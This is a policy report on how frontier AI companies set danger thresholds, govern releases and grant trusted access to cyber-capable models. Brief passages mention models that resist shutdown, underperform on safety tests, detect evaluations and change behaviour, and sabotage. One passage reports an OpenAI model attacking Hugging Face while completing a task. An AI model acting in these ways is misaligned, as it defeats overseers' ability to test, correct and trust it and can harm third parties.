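# Frontier AI developers as government contractors and quasi-regulators: private control of dangerous capabilities and access

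## Three roles of AI companies and what counts as regulatory power

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are trained on very large datasets, and customers can use them for many tasks, from writing software to analysing intelligence. A handful of companies train them, and the best known in the United States are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI. These frontier developers sell AI to governments, decide which abilities of their own models are dangerous, and choose who may use the strongest models. For most hazardous products, different bodies do these jobs. A drug company sells a medicine, for example, but a public agency decides whether it is safe enough and doctors decide who gets it.

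AI companies began selling frontier models to the US government only recently. In June 2024 Anthropic stated that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified US government networks (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Military uses of Anthropic's models include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to a company statement quoted in an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing (2026). In August 2025 the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, arranged for all three branches of government to have Claude for one dollar (GSA, 2025).

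This is a small amount of money for the sellers. Even if the department spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, which was $47 billion. A company with that much revenue can afford to lose the government as a customer, but the government could do far more damage if it scared off the company's other customers too.

Developers also define what counts as dangerous. A dangerous capability is a model ability that could help cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or assisting with biological weapons. A developer's published safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer also judges whether a model has reached a threshold. Since June 2026, the US government has been setting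 a separate threshold of its own. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the director of the National Security Agency to use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models".

Developers also control access to models, based on their judgement about danger. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, and said it had limited availability because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Schemes that give a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users are called trusted access programmes. The June order invites developers to show the government their covered models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and to choose those partners together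 with federal officials. An agency that wants such a model to defend its own networks may therefore be a customer, an overseer and an applicant for access with the same company.

### Dual use, hosted models and open weights

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. Defenders have to find a vulnerability before they can repair it, and they often have to write a working attack to show that it matters. Attackers start by doing the same work. A model that is good at this work helps both a hospital's security team and an extortion gang, and the two may type the same request. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an international expert panel's conclusion that it can be difficult to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive work. A company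 can still block the most obvious abuses, but for other requests it has to consider who is asking, so it ends up vetting people and organisations.

Vetting works only while the company keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that turn an input into an output. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and customers send requests over a network. The developer can read and filter those requests, ban a user or shut off the model. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for every customer after the US government told it in a letter to cut off foreign nationals (Hendrix 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

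Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, study and modify them, and run the models on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and says users can remove the safeguards more easily. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers also lose monitoring, filters and user bans, which all depend on control over access. Developers can still train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter them.

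Open weights also limit how long anyone can control a dangerous capability. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous capability. But if the estimate is roughly right, withholding a model mostly gives defenders more time.

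### Regulation, market power and the right to refuse

In everyday speech, regulation means rules that a government agency makes for business, but scholars often use the word more widely. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin asked why the same society controls some risks tightly and others hardly at all. They broke any system for controlling risk into components, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists as standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification. The idea comes from the theory of control systems. A thermostat, for example, needs all three components to control a room's temperature: a chosen temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns the boiler on or off.

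The legal scholar Julia Black built on this, defining regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", guided by a stated standard or purpose and aimed at a result that the regulator can at least roughly describe. It may involve the same mechanisms of standards, information and behaviour change. Her definition differs from the thermostat model in requiring intention, which rules out market forces and social habits, however strongly they shape what people do. It also differs in requiring only an attempt, so a scheme that fails is still regulation. Neither definition requires the regulator to be a state.

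Regulatory power is the ability to set standards for others, find out whether they meet them, and change their behaviour when they do not. A developer with a hosted model appears to have all three abilities over its customers. It sets standards through its usage policy, the contract terms that forbid certain uses, gathers information through monitoring, and changes behaviour through warnings and bans. A safety framework, by contrast, mainly binds the company that wrote it. It affects others only through what the company then sells, to whom and on what terms.

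Market power, unlike regulatory power, is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to rivals. A firm can have plenty of it without caring what its customers do. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", citing market share, revenue growth and model capability, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He concluded that the two companies could slow down without anyone's permission. The duopoly claim is about how few sellers there are at the top, and it leaves open whether they govern anyone. It is also disputed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware that these companies "don't have huge moats".

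The dispute still matters for regulatory power, because a standard constrains only people who cannot easily buy from someone else. Both men could be right about different customers. A four-month lead matters little to a firm that wants its documents summarised, but it matters a lot to a bank whose attackers may soon have the same tools.

A refusal to sell starts to look like regulation when the seller applies published rules to a whole class of customers, monitors them, and cuts off those who break the rules. A printer who turns down a job, or a consultant who drops a difficult client, is using a freedom that nearly every seller has. Each makes a single decision without a written standard and does not monitor the client afterward. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of refusal. A usage policy is closer to an agency's regulation when the company constantly monitors compliance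 than when nobody enforces it.

Black also warned that people sometimes call a practice "regulation" because they want to hold it to government standards, and then treat the label as proof that those standards apply. Anyone who thinks private companies owe the public explanations has to argue for that separately.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's article about the institutions of the European Union, provides the most useful definition here of the accountability that the companies would owe. Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a word no one could be against, and narrowed it to a particular relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor might be an official, an agency or another organisation. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

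Bovens counted seven elements of accountability. An actor has a relationship with a forum and is obliged to explain and justify its conduct; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars disputed the last element because they thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. Besides fines, the consequences can include a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. They can also come from a body other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

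Several things that people call accountability fail this test. Publishing documents fails because general readers are not a forum and may have no way to ask questions. Consultation fails because it happens before a decision, while accountability concerns decisions already made. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that six technology companies agreed in September 2026 to outside audits. These could pass the test even though no law requires them, but only if the auditor can ask any question and its verdict can have negative consequences for the company.

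Bovens had bodies with public authority in mind. Whether a company that restricts its own product belongs with them is the point in dispute.

### Five questions

Taken together, the two definitions yield five questions that anyone can put to a company, a government or the two acting jointly:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who checks whether others meet it?
3. Who can impose a cost on those who do not?
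4. Can the affected party go elsewhere?
5. Can it appeal to someone other than the body that made the decision?

Regulation consists of setting standards, checking whether people meet them, and penalizing those who don't. A company's refusal to deal with someone is ordinary unless they can't go elsewhere, in which case the company has power over them. An appeal goes to what Bovens calls a forum, a body that can question a decision, judge it, and attach consequences to its judgement.

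Suppose a card-payment network drops an online vitamin shop because too many buyers have disputed their charges. The network sets the limit on disputes, counts them, and can fine the shop or cut it off. The shop can still take bank transfers or another card, but it will lose buyers who carry only that network's card. If the shop can appeal only to a department of the same network, then the network has written the rule, enforced it and heard the complaint. The decision may still be right, since the buyers may have had good reason to complain. But the shop's owner would feel governed in a way that a customer turned away from a café would not, because the customer can easily go to another café.

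Governments do not necessarily do better. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that nobody knows which US agency will judge whether AI companies keep their commitments or what would count as a breach, and that the executive can punish a company without publishing its reasons. Those are failures on both the standard and the check. The June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models and, like most such orders, creates no right that companies can enforce in court. A company can still sue under other laws, as Anthropic did in March 2026, and have its case heard outside the agency that acted against it.

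### Dated list of events, 2023 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service and *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) record most of the events in the government's dispute with Anthropic.

- July and September 2023: AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in two rounds; The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* covers the later one.
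- June 2024: Anthropic announces that its models are running on classified US government networks.
- August 2024: Anthropic agrees to let a US government centre test its models before and after release, as Anthropic (2025) told Congress.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.
- July 2025: The Department of Defense awards contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
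- 12 August 2025: The General Services Administration announces the one-dollar Claude agreement.
- 24 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of its models.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces a supply-chain risk designation.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI announces a deal for the Pentagon's classified network, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI*.
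- 9 March 2026: Anthropic files two lawsuits against the government.
- 26 March 2026: A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the ban and one designation.
- April 2026: Anthropic releases Mythos Preview to about 50 partners.
- 8 April 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces classified-network deals with eight companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*.
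- 5 May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone.
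- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions.
- 4 August 2026: The White House meets AI companies about a voluntary review framework that it keeps private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
- 27 August 2026: The California judge strikes down one supply-chain risk designation.
- 25 September 2026: The Washington appeals court upholds the other.
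- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, in a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reprinted.

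## How companies decide which capabilities are dangerous

A safety framework is a procedure that a developer writes for itself. The developer names a kind of harm, describes how capable a model would have to be to help cause it, tests new models against that description, interprets the results, and has someone decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. It covers 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, which both companies have since replaced.

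Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

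### Naming the harm

The frameworks cover only very large harms. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that used a model to shut down one hospital would fall well short of either definition. The companies deal with crimes of that size through usage policies and ordinary monitoring.

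OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to repair. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

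Some dangers go on a second list for further study, with no thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The same list includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests. Because dangers must be measurable to get a threshold, a company can leave one off when no good test exists, although the lack of a test is also a reason to worry.

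The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a threshold for a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act against their own interests or beliefs. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that much of the problem needs a response from society and that its product rules already forbid political manipulation. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still track it. Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

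The lists differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google both have a cyber threshold. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, models that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic nevertheless withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its cyber abilities.

### Writing the threshold

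All three companies have a threshold for models that help people make biological weapons, so the wording is easiest to compare there.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
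| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it had crossed a danger threshold. Suppose the model could coach a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but could not help spread it. It would probably reach OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It might not reach Anthropic's, which includes deployment. Google would have to estimate how many more people would try, how often they would succeed and how many victims there would be, because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

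Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for weapons that do not exist yet. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit to build a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. In April 2026, Google instead added a lower level, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

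Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. A model at OpenAI's High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. Google releases a model that has crossed a threshold only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. For its main thresholds, it requires a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and exemptions for trusted users.

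### Testing a model and interpreting the results

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They also give the model the best software tools available, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of its abilities, since outsiders may later find ways to improve its performance. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can order a slower study, such as one in which people do real laboratory work with the model's help.

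Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each of its main thresholds so that a model does not cross a main threshold unnoticed between rounds of testing. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Its staff have since had to argue from whatever evidence they have, and under the current policy they do so in a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

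Test results are often hard to interpret. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February 2026 rewrite, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test of biological knowledge does not show that a novice could make a weapon, so the company could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

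The same thing happened with automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in force at the time, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. That is a sensible way to handle an unclear result, but it depends on the company choosing caution even when doing so is expensive.

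Tests can make a model look safer than it is in two ways. First, testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though the company judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. Second, the model may recognise the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, a problem that more disclosure by the company does not solve. OpenAI responds by changing the test or assuming the highest score the model could plausibly have got.

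These decisions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI bases its finding on the "totality of available evidence" as well as evaluation scores. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says that safeguards should balance safety with innovation. The outcome in borderline cases therefore depends heavily on who decides.

### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate decides. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then recommends what to do. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can reject the group's advice, and can also decide without waiting for it, since OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster".

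The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The nonprofit's directors can therefore overrule a release, but the framework does not require their approval beforehand. They have to notice a bad decision and step in, perhaps after the model is in use.

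At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make the final decision. They send it with the Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy gives it no general veto over releases. It also cannot block a change to the policy, because the board approves changes and only has to consult the trust.

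The trust does have a veto in one situation. Both the board and the trust must approve the report if a "major role" in Anthropic's case for going ahead is played by the argument that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. The policy does not specify how large a "major role" is, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets it. An officer who wanted to avoid the veto would have some room to do so, although at least 200 employees see the full report and can complain confidentially if they think the company has broken its rules.

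Google's framework gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and describes legal, compliance and safety reviews in general terms. Google does not name the executive responsible, so an outsider who disagreed with a release would not know whom to ask. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review of the framework, welcomed the new lower thresholds and stronger security, but called the governance section thin and found little accountability to anyone outside the company.

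### How the process worked for Astra and Mythos Preview

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's written threshold for Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

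Before it was certain, the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

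Astra was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited an incident in which another of the company's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, while trying to complete a task, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

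The threshold seems to have worked in one respect, since OpenAI delayed valuable work because of it. But version 2 of the framework contained no safeguards standard for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had written one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting it eleven days after pausing work on Astra. The people deciding which safeguards were good enough therefore had to do so while a finished or nearly finished product was on hold, a pressure that rules written in advance are meant to remove.

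Anthropic reached a similar result with Mythos Preview in a different way. The changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy records no cyber threshold added or removed after the February rewrite, so the version in force in April had none and did not require Anthropic to limit the release. The policy did permit a limit, since a revision of 2 April had clarified that Anthropic could pause development or release whenever it thought this appropriate.

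A reader of the two frameworks alone would have expected OpenAI to restrict a model for its cyber abilities, but would have had no particular reason to expect Anthropic to do so. Anthropic's decision may well have been right. But when such a decision is voluntary, outsiders have little basis for predicting the next one, and they cannot accuse the company of breaking a promise if it decides differently.

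### How the companies have loosened their commitments

Anthropic's first policy promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the matching safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place, but it permitted temporary measures when those safeguards could not be ready at once.

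Version 3.0 removed the general promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter on its own. It gave three reasons: the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the possibility that one company could not build the higher-level safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

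Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and its own measures are weaker. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to.

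The argument about careless rivals has some merit, since a pause by one company does little good if another builds the same model a month later. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and none has to show that its own pause would have been useless. The old promise would have hurt Anthropic most in the cases where it mattered.

OpenAI made a similar change on 15 April 2025, allowing itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google also considers what other public models can do, as one factor among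 several, but its framework does not require it to announce when the comparison was decisive.

These clauses partly undo the effect of the baselines in the thresholds. A company that compares its model with the tools of 2021 cannot claim the model is harmless on the grounds that last month's models were nearly as good, but the clauses let it make much the same claim when it chooses safeguards.

The 2025 revision also ended OpenAI's commitment, reported by Fortune (2025), not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The company can now release a High model once it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger. OpenAI said that the "low" and "medium" levels had played no part in its work, and that rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to measure the safeguards.

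Experts disagreed about OpenAI's revised framework. Some praised the clearer categories and the attention to models that evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new structure as more sensible and welcomed the coverage of models used inside the company. But it also argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that safeguards work.

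Companies have also loosened their policies in smaller ways. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finding that it had missed the old deadline by three days and that frequent testing left too little time for better methods. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it dropped the requirement that they prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of such a theft.

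Other revisions have added constraints. The trust gained the power to demand outside reviews on 29 April 2026, and Google's latest version requires better protection against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals. But Anthropic and OpenAI are still generally moving from fixed rules about when to stop towards published explanations of why they went ahead.

### The case for and against company thresholds

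A developer knows its model better than anyone else and has it months before the public does. The developer can test a version that doesn't refuse requests, watch for dangerous abilities as they appear during training, and act before the model is released. An outside body could do this only if the company gave it the same access.

Companies can also change their rules quickly. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) find that thresholds set by developers are fast but unverified, while those set by law are authoritative but slow and coarse. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can check that number easily, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. By contrast, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and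 July 2026, and in one it rewrote its definition of a novel biological weapon threat to match the danger better.

The voluntary frameworks have also influenced company practice and the law. Anthropic says its policy forced it to build better classifiers against biological misuse, and other companies have adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have since started requiring developers to publish frameworks.

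The first objection to letting companies decide which capabilities are dangerous is the conflict of interest. The company that hopes to sell the model also writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the scores and approves the release. Outsiders may not know who does the testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI insisted that the team remained.

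Because a company can revise its framework quickly, it can remove an inconvenient rule as fast as it can add a useful one. Companies also look hardest for the harms they have listed. If a framework omits persuasion, it doesn't require anyone at the company to check whether the next model is dangerously persuasive, or to hold the model back if it is.

The first argument for company thresholds, that a developer knows its own model, is the strongest, but it does not justify all the decisions companies have taken on. This knowledge is a good reason for a developer to run tests and propose safeguards. It is a much weaker reason for the developer to decide how much risk other people should bear, since someone can know how a model works without knowing what level of danger is acceptable. Anthropic accepts a version of this point in its own policy, where it writes that the best arrangement would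 probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

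## How companies grant, refuse and withdraw access

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public can still sell it to selected customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with their best models for cybersecurity, through trusted access programmes. These work much like a licence to use explosives, except that the seller issues the licence instead of a public agency. Applicants prove who they are, explain what they want the model for and accept conditions, and they can lose access if they break them.

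Anthropic has run two access programmes. In Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Its Cyber Verification Program takes applications, and since October 2026 it has covered Glasswing's members too. OpenAI first called its programme Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its range of security products.

### Project Glasswing

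Anthropic's first partners were mostly large technology companies. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their job was to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse and much commercial software depends on.

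Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, and others supplied code used by governments and businesses worldwide. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, described the countries as friendly to the United States. They included Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in Europe. The list had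 no country in Africa or Latin America, though Anthropic said it intended to expand much further.

Anthropic said that a successful attack on any Glasswing member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the closest thing to a published selection criterion for Glasswing, but it is rough because Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate. A hospital group with two million patients would probably not meet it, even if an attack could hurt those patients badly.

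### Applying for access

Both companies now offer several levels of access. The higher levels allow more red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. This often involves writing an exploit, a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real |
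| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Red teaming and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Red teaming of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Red teaming, writing exploits and advanced research on vulnerabilities |

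Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what applicants need. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Red Team Access has further requirements, which a security firm can meet with an accreditation from a recognised testing scheme, membership of an international forum of incident responders, or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

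Anthropic therefore relies on other organisations for some of the vetting. This probably makes decisions faster and more consistent, but it favours people whose skills are already documented. Testers who work alone cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team Access decisions slower. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application in depth with the US government.

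OpenAI's published criteria are looser. The company weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An applicant could supply every document and still not know whether it met the last criterion. OpenAI also warns that buying its products does not guarantee access.

According to OpenAI, individual applicants must be adults with a paid account and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that they also go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use.

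OpenAI has given many more organisations access than Glasswing did. By 3 September 2026 it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement bodies, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers would have priority. The money would go to the United States first and then to partner countries.

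That was a big increase on the $10 million in credits that Gend's *Trusted Access for Cyber* reported for the earlier programme. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits are valued at the price the seller charges for its model, so they may cost the companies much less than these totals.

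### What approval unlocks

A separate filter may block a security request, or the model may refuse it because of how the company trained the model. Approval for Daybreak Blue removes the filters from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the trained refusals. Daybreak Red adds access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

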